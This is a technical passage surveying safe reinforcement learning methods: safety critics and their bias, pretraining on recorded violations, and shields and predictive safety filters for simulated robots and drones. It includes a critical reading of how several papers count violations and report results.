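Even after the first violation, a critic has few examples of danger. If one stored transition in 1,000 leads to a violation, a critic that always predicts no violation is right 99.9% of the time, and a random training batch of 256 transitions has a 77% chance of containing no dangerous ones. The shortage gets worse as the agent improves, because new data contain fewer violations. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Lipton and colleagues that agents forget dangerous states and periodically return to them.

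One remedy is to store dangerous transitions separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a critic that predicts the probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps. The critic learns from safe and unsafe transitions, which are kept in separate stores and mixed in a chosen ratio. This keeps old violations in the training data and is meant to help the critic miss fewer dangers.

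However, the ratio of safe to unsafe transitions in a batch affects the critic's scores. Suppose one in 1,000 transitions is unsafe, but half of those in each batch are. Unless training corrects for this, the critic will estimate a risk of about 91% for a state whose true risk is 1%. The agent would then avoid many actions that are nearly always harmless.

### Why risk estimates come out too low

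Random errors in a critic's estimates lead to systematic underestimates when an agent picks the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9. The recursion then passes this underestimate on to earlier states.

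Gao and colleagues tested the accuracy of the critics in CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, which estimate total future cost instead of a probability. They compared the estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low during training in several environments. An agent with such a critic can mistake a rewarding but dangerous action for a safe one.

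Drawing many actions and keeping the one with the lowest score can cause the same error. If 100 candidate actions all have a true risk of 0.3, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest score averages only 0.05. Errors for similar actions are usually correlated, so the real effect should be smaller, but it is still a good reason to make a critic conservative.

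*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) argues that underestimation matters more for costs than for rewards, because the agent compares a cost estimate with a fixed budget, while a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly. The paper therefore trains several cost critics and uses an upper estimate based on all of them, which leaves the agent fewer policies to choose from.

Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, stores states where the agent incurred a cost. It adds an extra cost to similar states and adjusts the amount based on the error in earlier estimates. They trained it for 10 million steps with six seeds and a budget of 25. On four tasks with a speed limit, its average cost stayed within the budget throughout training.

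They also replaced the extra cost with a constant. This reduced the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. So raising every estimate by the same amount is not a reliable substitute for knowing where the danger is. But a memory of past violations can't reveal a hazard unlike any the agent has met. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which deals with learning from recorded data alone, warns that deliberate overestimation can still leave some unfamiliar actions poorly estimated, so its method also lowers the estimated reward of such actions.

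### A risk estimate for a policy that keeps changing

The recursion assumes that the agent will keep following its current policy. Suppose an action takes the robot to a spot one step from a wall, and early in training the policy drives into the wall from there half the time. With γ_risk = 0.675, the action scores 0.5 × 0.675² = 0.23. Once the policy has learned to turn away 95% of the time, the correct score falls to 0.02, even though the environment is the same. If the policy later becomes riskier, the correct score rises again, and the critic underestimates the risk until it adjusts.

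Old data can also make the critic overestimate danger. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that in data from early random behaviour, even careful actions look dangerous because reckless ones followed them. They therefore train the critic on the behaviour of a policy whose risky actions the critic already blocks. This makes the estimates less pessimistic, but a state may then score as safe only because the critic blocks the one dangerous action there.

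### Tests of critic accuracy

If a critic's scores are meant as probabilities, a violation should follow about 20% of the actions that score 0.2. Critics that meet this condition are *calibrated*. A fixed intervention threshold depends on calibration, but some tests measure only whether a critic ranks states in the right order.

*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes a critic that helps decide which situations a legged robot should practise. Over six seeds, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.773 with the discounted safety cost that followed, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. This is good evidence that the critic can find risky situations. But rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving them all would leave it unchanged, even though a threshold such as 0.45 would then miss many violations.

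In their comparison, Gao and colleagues tested the size of the estimates and found them too low. Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether their critic had triggered the recovery policy before each violation. In a simulated maze, it had done so for more than 80% of violations; in those cases, either the warning came too late or the recovery policy failed to use it. On a physical surgical robot that worked from camera images, the critic had not triggered the recovery policy before any of the violations.

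## Pretraining a safety critic on recorded violations

A designer can give a safety critic examples of violations beforehand, from an easier task or staged accidents, instead of leaving it to learn from the agent's own violations. A fair count then has to include both these *recorded violations* and the *later violations* during task learning, and identify the system in which the recorded ones occurred.

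### Practising on an easier task

Srinivasan and colleagues let the agent fail where failure does little harm, such as in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot with a person nearby. Their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), trains a policy and a safety critic there, then transfers both to a more demanding target task.

During pretraining, the agent picks actions whose estimated risk is just below the permitted threshold. These actions reveal the most about where the boundary lies, and some of them end in failure. Srinivasan and colleagues also tune the threshold and the critic's discount factor in this phase, because trying bad settings on the target task would be unsafe. In the target task, the critic both filters the agent's actions and supplies the cost for a Lagrangian multiplier, as described in the previous section.

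A simulated four-legged robot, for example, practised walking at 0.3 metres per second for 500,000 pretraining steps and then had to walk at 0.4. A simulated hand with 24 joints practised quarter turns of a cube for a million steps and then had to turn the cube an additional eighth of a turn. In a navigation task with 50,000 steps of pretraining, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer, safe route around them.

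While learning the target tasks, the navigation agent fell into the lava about 1% of the time, and the four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time. Without a critic, the robot fell about three times as often after the same amount of practice, so the critic accounts for the difference. The hand dropped the cube less often with the critic than with any other method, but an agent without safety measures turned the cube more successfully.

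Failures still accumulate at these rates. If the 5% refers to episodes, 500,000 steps in episodes of at most 500 steps would include at least 1,000 episodes and at least 50 falls. Srinivasan and colleagues plot failure rates for the practice phase but don't report the total number of violations. All of the violations occurred in simulation.

### Staged collisions and a recovery policy

Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, uses simple controllers to cause violations deliberately. For navigation tasks, the controller starts the agent at a random position and steers it into the nearest obstacle. In two other tasks, a gripper has to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. The controller guides the gripper towards the red block and adds random noise to its movements once it is close, so the gripper often knocks something over. The recordings need not include any successful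 attempts.

Each recorded transition consists of a state, an action, the next state and a label for whether a violation occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues used these transitions to train the safety critic and a *recovery policy*, a backup controller that looks for the action with the lowest estimated risk. They tried two versions of the recovery policy. One is a neural network trained directly to lower the critic's score. The other learns a model of how the environment responds and uses it to plan 5 to 15 steps ahead, depending on the task.

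The agent then starts to learn its task with a separate *task policy*, which pursues reward and ignores safety. At each step, the task policy proposes an action a_task, and the agent carries out

- a_task, if Q(s, a_task) ≤ ε_risk;
- the recovery policy's action, if Q(s, a_task) > ε_risk,

where Q is the critic's score and ε_risk is the threshold.

This switch can prevent the task policy from learning about its own proposals. Suppose it proposes to drive forwards near a wall, and the recovery policy makes the robot reverse instead. If the robot stored only the command to reverse, the task policy would learn nothing about driving forwards and might propose it indefinitely. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the action for the task policy, storing the outcome under "forwards" so that it learns that this proposal takes the robot away from its goal. The critic and the recovery policy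 learn from the action the robot carried out. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

| Simulated task | Recorded transitions | With a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze, from images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 |

The six datasets contain 7,121 violations in total, all in simulation. A separate experiment used 649 violations recorded on a physical surgical robot.

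Thananjeyan and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter in the block-lifting task. Performance was much worse without pretraining. It fell far less when they kept pretraining but stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy afterwards, so most of the benefit came from the recordings.

The agent also did well with just 1,000 of the dataset's 20,000 transitions, and got significantly worse only with fewer than that. If the smaller set had the same share of violations, it contained about 18 instead of 363. On a real robot, 18 violations could be collected in an afternoon of careful tests, while collecting 363 could damage the robot enough to need repair.

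### The claim of 2 to 20 times better

Thananjeyan and colleagues report that Recovery RL trades successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation. They measure this by

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1),

with both totals counted from the start of task learning. The added ones prevent division by zero.

An agent with 299 successes and 9 violations scores 300/10 = 30, while one with the same number of successes and 99 violations scores 3. An agent can also raise its score by succeeding more often, without becoming any safer. When violations are very rare, a single one has a large effect. An agent with 299 successes scores 300 with no violations and 150 with one. This matters in the two simpler navigation tasks, where Recovery RL hardly ever violated the constraint.

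The ratio also leaves out recorded violations. Suppose both agents in the example had used the block-lifting dataset, which contains 363 violations. Counting these would change the scores to 300/373 = 0.80 and 300/463 = 0.65, and the tenfold advantage would shrink to 24%. Excluding them is reasonable if they occurred in a simulator, but would be misleading if they had damaged a real machine.

Most of the comparisons are fair in this respect because every method with a safety critic received the same recordings. The exceptions are the comparisons with a penalty method and with an agent that ignored the constraint, neither of which used recordings. If the second agent in the example had been a penalised agent without recordings, it would have kept its score of 3, above the first agent's 0.80.

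Thananjeyan and colleagues included the penalty method because it was simple and surprisingly effective. The best penalty ranged from 20 in one task to 3,000 in another, and they had to find each value by trial and error. The ratio also excludes the violations in those trial runs.

Recovery RL was among the safest methods in all six tasks. Where another method had fewer violations, Recovery RL succeeded more often. In the block-lifting tasks, this was true only of the version whose recovery policy planned ahead. The other version did much worse, possibly because planning compensates for errors in the critic.

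### Checking risk in the middle of an action

Recovery RL scores an action once, before it begins. But a robot arm carries out a 3-centimetre movement in many small control steps, and noise or unexpected contact can make the movement dangerous partway through. *Bresa* describes an arm whose critic scores every control step. If the risk exceeds the threshold, the arm stops the movement and switches to a recovery policy.

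The simulated arm has to move a peg through a narrow maze with four turns and three loose balls. It has no camera and finds its way by touch, so the rule allows contact with the walls but not a force above 30 newtons. A violation ends the episode.

The recordings consist of short random movements at five places in the maze. They contain 50,000 transitions, of which 6,034 are violations. The arm then trained for 500 episodes, and the results below are averages per run. The baseline also has a pretrained critic but checks the risk only before each movement.

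| | Violations | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Bresa, all 12 seeds | 165.6 | 81.6 |
| Baseline, all 12 seeds | 271.1 | 10.5 |
| Bresa, best three seeds | 148.0 | 236.3 |
| Baseline, best three seeds | 260.7 | 30.7 |

Over all 12 seeds, the more frequent checks reduced violations by 39%. A third of Bresa's episodes still ended in a violation, even though its critic had already learned from thousands of examples. Picking the best three seeds changes the number of violations only slightly but almost triples the successes, which makes the method look much more reliable than it is. All these violations occurred in simulation, and after longer training there, the policy completed ten runs on a physical arm without a violation.

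Bresa was also tested on a navigation task, with 100,000 recorded transitions and 5,000 violations. Safe transitions were discarded until violations made up at least 5% of the data, because otherwise the critic had too few unsafe examples. In 120 episodes of training, Bresa averaged 1.08 violations and the baseline averaged 2.08.

### A critic for whole manoeuvres

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, compared a pretrained critic with one that learns during the task. Their agent moves through a simulated city on a grid. Instead of single steps, it chooses *options*, which are fixed manoeuvres such as driving to the next intersection on the left. The critic estimates the probability that a whole manoeuvre will be safe:

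P(safe | s, o) = E[p_0 × p_1 × … × p_{T−1}],

where o is the option, T is its number of steps, and p_t is the probability that step t is safe. A probabilistic logic shield supplies each p_t from written rules and sensor readings. If each of 20 steps is 99% safe, the manoeuvre as a whole is about 82% safe. If one step certainly leads into a pedestrian, the estimate is zero.

The agent then multiplies its probability of choosing each action by the estimated probability that the action is safe, and rescales the results to add up to one. If it would have gone up 60% of the time and left 40%, and the safety estimates are 10% for up and 100% for left, it now goes up 13% of the time.

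An ordinary safety critic becomes outdated as the policy changes, as in the earlier example of the robot one step from a wall. This critic does not, because each manoeuvre follows a fixed procedure. The policy affects only how often the agent chooses a manoeuvre, not how dangerous it is. Ascari and colleagues can therefore pretrain the critic on data from any policy.

On the large map, the agent has to take a long detour around a military zone and, during school hours, around pedestrians. Over ten seeds and 500,000 steps, the agent with the pretrained critic committed almost no violations. An agent whose critic learned during the task committed 83% fewer violations than a Lagrangian agent. The chosen Lagrangian setting led to about 770 violations in the tuning runs, so an 83% reduction probably still left around 130.

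On a smaller map, the agent sometimes repeated its previous movement regardless of the action it chose, which made braking unreliable. Here the pretrained critic reduced violations by 99% relative to the Lagrangian agent, and the online critic by 80%. Compared with a shield that checked only one step ahead, the reductions were 98% and 75%.

Ascari and colleagues also tried six fixed penalties between 0.1 and 1, in a task where reaching the goal earned 1. On the large map, no penalty produced an agent that reached the goal, and each led to about 140 violations. On the smaller map, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.9 cut violations from 112 to 94, a much smaller reduction than either critic achieved.

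However, the critics had help that the penalised agents lacked. Ascari and colleagues supplied the safety rules and assumed that the rules were correct and that the sensors made no errors. The critics only had to learn which manoeuvres led to violations involving pedestrians or the military zone, not that these were forbidden.

They don't report how many violations occurred while they pretrained the critic. In principle, there could have been very few. When the rules give the next step a safety of zero, the critic's estimate for that step is zero whatever happens afterwards. The agent could therefore stop in front of the pedestrian and still learn that the manoeuvre was unsafe.

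### When recorded violations are worth their cost

| Experiment | Recorded violations | Later violations per run | What bore the recorded ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL, four-legged robot | plotted, no total | about 5% of the time | simulated robot |
| Recovery RL, lifting a block | 363 | plotted, no total | simulated gripper |
| Bresa, maze | 6,034 | 165.6 | simulated arm |
| Bresa, navigation | 5,000 | 1.08 | simulated point |
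| Option shielding, large map, pretrained critic | not reported | almost none | simulated city |

In both Bresa experiments, recorded violations far outnumber later ones. This is not necessarily a bad exchange, because a recorded violation may be much less harmful. Let R be the number of recorded violations, w the harm of each relative to a later one, and V the number of later violations that the recordings prevent. Making the recordings reduces total harm if

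wR < V.

In a simulator w is close to zero, so almost any number of recorded violations is acceptable. If a person stages gentle collisions with a real robot, w might be 0.1. At that weight, 363 recorded violations would have to prevent at least 37 later ones, and 18 would have to prevent two. The same recordings can also serve several tasks in the same environment, and V is then the total across those tasks.

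None of these experiments provides enough numbers to test the condition. R is known for Recovery RL, but Thananjeyan and colleagues show the effect of leaving out pretraining only in a plot. Both agents in the Bresa experiments used recordings, so the difference between their results reflects the more frequent checks, not the value of the data. Ascari and colleagues measured the benefit of pretraining but don't give R.

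### When the recordings do not cover the new task

The recordings help only if the agent later encounters similar situations. The robot described earlier can stop within 0.3 metres at 0.4 metres per second, but not at 1 metre per second. If all its recordings come from speeds up to 0.4 metres per second, they contain no collisions in which it started braking 0.3 metres from a wall. A critic trained on them may classify that distance as safe even at 1 metre per second, when the robot would hit the wall.

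Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL keeps risk below its threshold throughout the target task, but they assume the practice data cover every state and action the agent will meet there. This assumption probably fails for a robot that has to walk a third faster than before. They also assume that the critic is exact, and that any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold. With the default threshold of 0.1, the proof doesn't apply if an action makes the robot fall one time in twenty. They say their experiments don't rely on these assumptions.

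Poor coverage can also make an agent too cautious. When Srinivasan and colleagues kept training the critic during the four-legged robot's faster walk, the robot earned considerably more reward, because the pretrained critic had been too pessimistic. With the cube, the cautious critic reduced both drops and performance.

The mismatch can be subtle. Bresa's critic scores small control steps, so its inputs are mostly small movements. Pretraining it on movements of all sizes in equal proportion made it inaccurate at the start, and the agent learned much less well, even though the maze and the rule were the same. The recordings had to include more small movements.

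Coverage is easier to achieve if the same physics applies everywhere, because a robot that can balance in one part of a room can usually balance in another. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, applied this idea to a cart that balances a pole and to a drone. They first trained a safety policy in simulation, where they could start the system in any state. They then froze this policy and trained a second one to reach different positions. The safety policy took over if its critics estimated that it would need too long to return to a stable state.

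The cart or drone made a mistake if it left its permitted area or tilted too far, and this ended the episode. During exploration, the cart made between 0 and 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps, and the drone made at most 7 in a million. These counts exclude pretraining, which lasted 2 million steps for the cart and 2.5 million for the drone. Pretraining must have involved mistakes too, because it started with 5,000 steps of random actions, and neither system can act randomly for long without making one.

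The number of mistakes depended heavily on the pretraining run. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies for the cart and used each in three exploration runs. One policy led to no mistakes in any run, while the worst led to more than 25 in a run. The safety policy was already in control when each mistake happened, so the danger had been detected too late. In a typical case, the critics' estimates differed widely just before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states.

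Such disagreement could be a warning that the recordings do not cover a situation. A lower threshold also helps, but the cart then reaches fewer of its goals. With the strictest setting tested, it made no mistakes in any run but reached few of the positions it was supposed to learn. Even with the preferred setting, it reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent without protection.

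### Learning only from recordings

An agent could learn the task itself from offline data and not act until training is over, so by definition it would commit no violations during training. Whether this avoids the problem depends on where the data come from and what the agent does once it starts to act.

Offline learning from recorded violations still requires the violations to happen, but they may do less harm than violations during training. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that their own recordings contain violations, but point out that a person can supervise the collection, which makes the violations less dangerous than those of an untrained agent. Using records of accidents that have already happened, such as the car accident records that Srinivasan and colleagues mention, causes no additional harm.

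If the data contain only safe behaviour, the agent can't distinguish a forbidden action from a harmless one that nobody tried. If it stays close to the recorded behaviour, it also avoids better actions that would have been safe, like the agent with low starting estimates described earlier. If it departs from the recordings, its first violations happen during deployment, after the count of training violations has ended.

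An agent that keeps learning can correct its critic after such a violation, while one that has stopped learning may repeat the violation. Results with frozen safety components suggest that good coverage can make this risk small. Recovery RL lost relatively little when its critic and recovery policy stopped learning, and one frozen safety policy kept the cart free of mistakes in three runs. But the other policies for the cart show that the risk is not always small, even after millions of steps of practice in a simulator that can start from any state.

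Good coverage usually requires prior knowledge as well. The controller in Recovery RL's navigation tasks needed the obstacles' locations to steer an agent into the nearest one from anywhere on the map. A designer could also have used those locations to block the collisions directly.

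## How a shield prevents violations from the first step

A designer who knows where the walls are and how well a robot brakes can work out which commands would lead to a collision without causing one. A shield automates this calculation. It uses a safety rule and a model of what can happen after each action to compute the set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever. From the start of training, when the agent acts randomly, the shield blocks every action that might take the robot out of this set.

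### The braking robot

Suppose the robot is D cells from a wall and moves at speed v. At each step it raises its speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or keeps it, and then moves that many cells. It crashes if D falls to 0 or below. If it brakes as hard as it can, it covers

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

cells before it stops, so it is safe only if D exceeds v(v − 1)/2.

At D = 6 and v = 3, the robot is still safe because it needs more than 3 cells and has 6. The table shows where each command would take it.

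| Command | New speed | New distance | Distance must exceed | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 4 | 2 | 6 | blocks |
| Keep speed | 3 | 3 | 3 | blocks |
| Brake | 2 | 4 | 1 | allows |

None of the three commands causes a crash on this move. But if the robot keeps its speed, it will hit the wall two moves later even if it brakes fully on both. The first of these moves takes it to 1 cell from the wall at speed 2, and the second takes it into the wall at speed 1. If it accelerates now, it crashes one move sooner. The shield therefore allows only braking, whereas a cost signal would register the collision only when it happened.

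### Computing the safe set

The robot's safe set has a simple formula, but most systems need a general procedure for finding theirs. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses actions, and the environment can respond in any way the model permits. The agent wins if it never enters a forbidden state. The *winning region*, W, is the set of states from which the agent can win no matter what the environment does.

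A computer can find W by elimination. It starts with every state that obeys the rule and removes those in which every action might lead outside the set. It then repeats this step with the smaller set until nothing changes. For the robot, the first pass removes D = 1 at v = 2, because even braking hits the wall. The second removes D = 3 at v = 3, because braking leads to the state just removed, and the third removes D = 6 at v = 4 for the same reason. The shield then permits an action only if every outcome in the model lies in W.

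The rule can also apply to sequences of actions. Alshiekh and colleagues write rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "at the next step". In one of their examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

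The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres while nothing flows out, so opening the valve at 94 could fill the tank. The game has 602 states because the shield must track the valve's recent positions as well as the water level.

### The guarantee and its conditions

In every state in W, at least one action keeps the agent in W. The shield therefore always has a safe action to permit, and an agent that starts in W stays there. The proof holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so it covers untrained agents as well as trained ones. It depends on several conditions, each of which can fail for the braking robot.

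| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The rule covers every outcome the designer wants to prevent | The rule mentions walls but not people |
| The model includes everything that can happen | The brakes fail |
| The agent starts in W | Training starts at D = 3 and v = 3 |
| The shield has the correct state | A sensor reads D = 7 when D is 6, so the shield lets the robot keep its speed |
| The shield stays on | The designer removes it after training |

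Suppose the brakes fail once at D = 6 and v = 3. The shield commands speed 2, but the robot stays at speed 3 and moves to D = 3. It has now left W, so the guarantee no longer holds, and the robot will hit the wall even if the brakes work from then on.

This is consistent with the proof, which allows a violation only after the environment has departed from the model. Alshiekh and colleagues count any such departure as a win for the agent, because the shield has to work only where the model is correct. As written, their construction permits every action after the brakes have failed, including acceleration. Braking would still reduce the speed at impact from 3 to 1, so a designer would want a separate rule for this case.

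The designer could instead include brake failure in the model. If the brakes can fail at most once, the worst moment is the first braking step, when a failure adds v cells to the stopping distance. D must then exceed

v(v − 1)/2 + v = v(v + 1)/2.

At speed 3 the robot now needs at least 7 cells instead of 4, so this shield would never have let it reach D = 6 at that speed. If the brakes can fail any number of times, the only safe speed is zero, so the shield never lets the robot move. This is true however unlikely the failures are, because the game includes every possible outcome but not its probability.

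Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as its model allows. For every action it blocks, there is an environment, consistent with the model and the observations so far, in which the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. The real environment may be different, so a blocked action might have been safe. In the water tank, for example, the shield sometimes forbids closing the valve because the tank could run dry if water is drawn, even when no one would have drawn any. The number of blocked actions therefore doesn't measure how many violations the shield prevented.

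### What the agent learns from a replaced action

If the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, the agent never tries the others and learns nothing about them. If it replaces unsafe actions after the agent has chosen, the designer has to decide what the agent should record.

Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate at D = 6 and v = 3, and the shield brakes. The agent can store the result under "accelerate", as Recovery RL does with its relabelled actions. It then learns that accelerating takes the robot safely to D = 4 at speed 2, exactly as braking does. This is true while the shield is on, so the agent has no reason to prefer one command over the other. Without the shield, the same policy may accelerate into the wall.

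Alternatively, the designer can subtract a penalty for the unsafe proposal. The agent then learns that accelerating is bad at this distance without ever hitting the wall. If a shield can identify unsafe proposals, the designer can penalize them before any violation occurs, but the information about what is unsafe then comes from the shield's model. Alshiekh and colleagues note that even this penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training with either approach.

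They also suggest that the agent rank several actions. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action and chooses a different one only if none of the ranked actions is safe. If the agent ranks accelerating first and keeping speed second, the shield rejects both and brakes. The agent can then update its estimates for all three actions after a single move.

### A predictive safety filter on a simulated drone

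A drone's position, speed and tilt vary continuously, so its states can't be listed like those of the water tank. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses a predictive safety filter, a kind of shield that checks each command as it arrives. The filter searches for a safe plan whose first command is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed. In the paper's simulation, the plan covers the next 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. It must keep the drone within the limits for every model error up to a fixed size, and end in a region where a known controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely.

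The simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, with limits on position, speed, tilt and rotation. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so an agent that followed the path exactly would violate them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained one group of agents without a filter, some with a fixed penalty for each violation. The other group had the filter, safe starting states and a penalty proportional to the square of each correction. The returns in the table are averages over five seeds, out of a possible 250.

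| Training | Steps with a violation in training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty 0.1 | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty 1 | 74.5% | 199 | 207 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 0.23% | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |

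With 250 steps per episode, a violation rate of 0.22% is about one violation every two episodes, compared with 168 to 207 per episode without the filter. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 led to more violations, though the results varied between seeds, and training failed to converge with penalties above 1.

The remaining 0.22% comes from a compromise in the filter. A strict filter cannot produce a command when no plan satisfies every limit, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues *softened* the limits. A plan may exceed them, but the filter's calculation adds a penalty that grows with the excess. The filter can then always find a plan, though the plan may include a small violation. During the evaluation flights, the filter kept every controller within its limits.

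The last column shows how much some agents relied on the filter. With a correction weight of 1, the average return fell from 214 to 31 when the filter was switched off. With a weight of 10, it stayed at 211, but these agents still broke the limits, so a high return without the filter was no evidence that an agent had learned to stay within them.

A second experiment used a more realistic simulation with noise and randomly varied physics. The filtered agents broke the limits on 2.7% to 11.9% of training steps, compared with 14.3% for agents with a penalty of 1 and 47.7% for agents with neither a filter nor a penalty. The filter's model was less accurate than in the first experiment, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the allowance for model error below the largest measured error because the data contained many outliers. Some movements therefore differed from the model's predictions by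 more than the allowance, and the filter's advantage over a fixed penalty was much smaller than in the first experiment.

### PS2-RL against small and large penalties

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, which avoids calculating the whole safe set. A designer certifies only a small region where a simple controller can keep the system indefinitely, such as level hovering for a drone. In the first phase of training, a separate policy learns to reach this region quickly and safely. A state then counts as safe if, in a simulation starting from that state, the policy reaches the region within a fixed time without violating a constraint.

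The second phase trains the agent on its task. The final layer of its network changes each proposed command to the nearest one that keeps such a rescue possible. The learning algorithm can calculate how this layer's output changes with the proposed command, so the agent learns to propose commands that work well after correction.

Yun and colleagues compared PS2-RL with agents that received a penalty of 1 or 1,000 for each step outside the safe set. In one task, a vehicle follows a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but its lane extends only 1.8 metres. In the other, a drone flies a vertical loop that rises above a 3-metre ceiling. They trained each method with ten seeds and tested each agent in 1,000 episodes. An episode counted as safe only if the agent stayed within the limits at every step.

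| Method | Lane: safe test episodes | Lane: sideways error | Drone: safe test episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

With the large penalty, the vehicle was safe and the drone was almost perfectly safe, rising at most 4 millimetres above its ceiling. But the penalty made them too cautious, and their errors were roughly twice those of PS2-RL.

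The small penalty is a weak baseline because an agent trained with it is better off breaking the rule at the widest point of the path. The vehicle loses 50 × (e/1.8)² points per step for a sideways error of e metres. Staying at the edge of the lane at that point means an error of 0.7 metres and a loss of about 7.6 points, whereas the penalty for leaving the lane is 1 point. A penalty between 1 and 1,000 might have produced a safe, less cautious agent, but the comparison doesn't include one.

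The table's figures all come from evaluation, so they don't measure how often the penalised agents broke the rule during training. For PS2-RL, a safety proof covers the second phase of training. It holds for any policy behind the final layer, trained or not, if the model is exact, the vehicle or drone starts in a certified state, and the controller makes decisions often enough to prevent violations between them.

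The proof doesn't cover the first phase of training, which lasted 3 million steps for the vehicle and 5 million for the drone. Episodes in this phase end when the rescue policy reaches the certified region or breaks a limit, so it can learn from violations. The drone's task policy, like the penalised drone policies, also started from a policy that had learned the loop with no safety mechanism. All this training took place in simulation, but a count that began with the second phase would leave out these earlier violations.

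In Yun and colleagues' drone experiments, the final layer provided the safety, and training with it mainly improved performance. When they removed the layer from their best policy after training, the drone rose above the ceiling in every test episode, by an average of 0.49 metres at its highest point. Every episode was safe when they added the layer to a policy trained without it, but training with the layer reduced errors by 41% to 45%.

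### When the guarantee becomes a probability

A shield that considers every possible outcome cannot account for how unlikely some of them are. Probabilistic logic shields, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, can do so because their rules allow uncertain facts. For example, a neural network might estimate from a camera image that there is a 20% chance of a glass door ahead. Ascari and colleagues explain that the shield combines such estimates with written rules to calculate the probability that each action is safe in the current state, then reweights the agent's choices by these probabilities. Their own agent reweights whole manoeuvres in the same way.

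An action that is certainly unsafe gets a probability of zero, so the shield blocks it as an ordinary shield would. Otherwise the shield only makes the action less likely, and the robot may still take it often if the policy gave it a high probability to begin with. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a glass door ahead, and the robot would drive forwards 90% of the time and turn away, which is always safe, 10% of the time. With the shield, it still drives forwards 88% of the time, and its risk of a collision falls only from 18% to 17.6%. If a door is 99% likely, the shielded robot drives forwards just 8% of the time, and the risk falls from 89% to about 8%.

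Small risks also add up over many steps. The accuracy of the probabilities depends on the estimates used to compute them. If the network fails to detect the door, the shield calculates that driving forwards is safe.

Probabilistic logic shields don't need a model of how the environment changes, but without one they usually look only one step ahead. At D = 6 and v = 3, such a shield allows all three commands, because none causes a crash on the next move. If the robot keeps its speed, it reaches D = 3, where the shield allows only braking. Braking leaves the robot at D = 1 and v = 2, where every command leads to a crash and therefore has a weight of zero.

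A designer can include future steps in the rules, but this requires knowing how the environment changes and takes much more computation. Probabilistic Option Shielding, described in the previous section, instead learns how safe whole manoeuvres are.

### Objections to shielding

The calculation grows quickly with the number of variables, which is a common objection to shields. A robot that can be at 100 distances and 10 speeds has 1,000 states, but two such robots together have a million. A grid with 100 values for each of ten variables would have 10^20 points. Alshiekh and colleagues reply that the shield needs only the variables that matter for safety. Their tank has a heater whose energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, and the agent can learn this relationship without the shield representing it.

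PS2-RL avoids the grid by simulating its rescue policy only from the current state. For the drone, which has ten state variables, choosing a command takes 0.62 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds between decisions. When Yun and colleagues added two walls to the ceiling, the layer had to satisfy 312 inequalities instead of 110, but each decision took only 32% longer. Even without the walls, training took almost 13 hours on one graphics processor, plus 40 minutes for the rescue policy.

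The predictive filter made each training step about five times slower in the first drone simulation. But agents with the filter and safe starting states needed only 40% as many steps to pass a return of 200 as agents with neither, which made up for part of the extra time. In the more realistic simulation, where the physics took longer to calculate, a filtered step took only about 14% longer than an unfiltered one.

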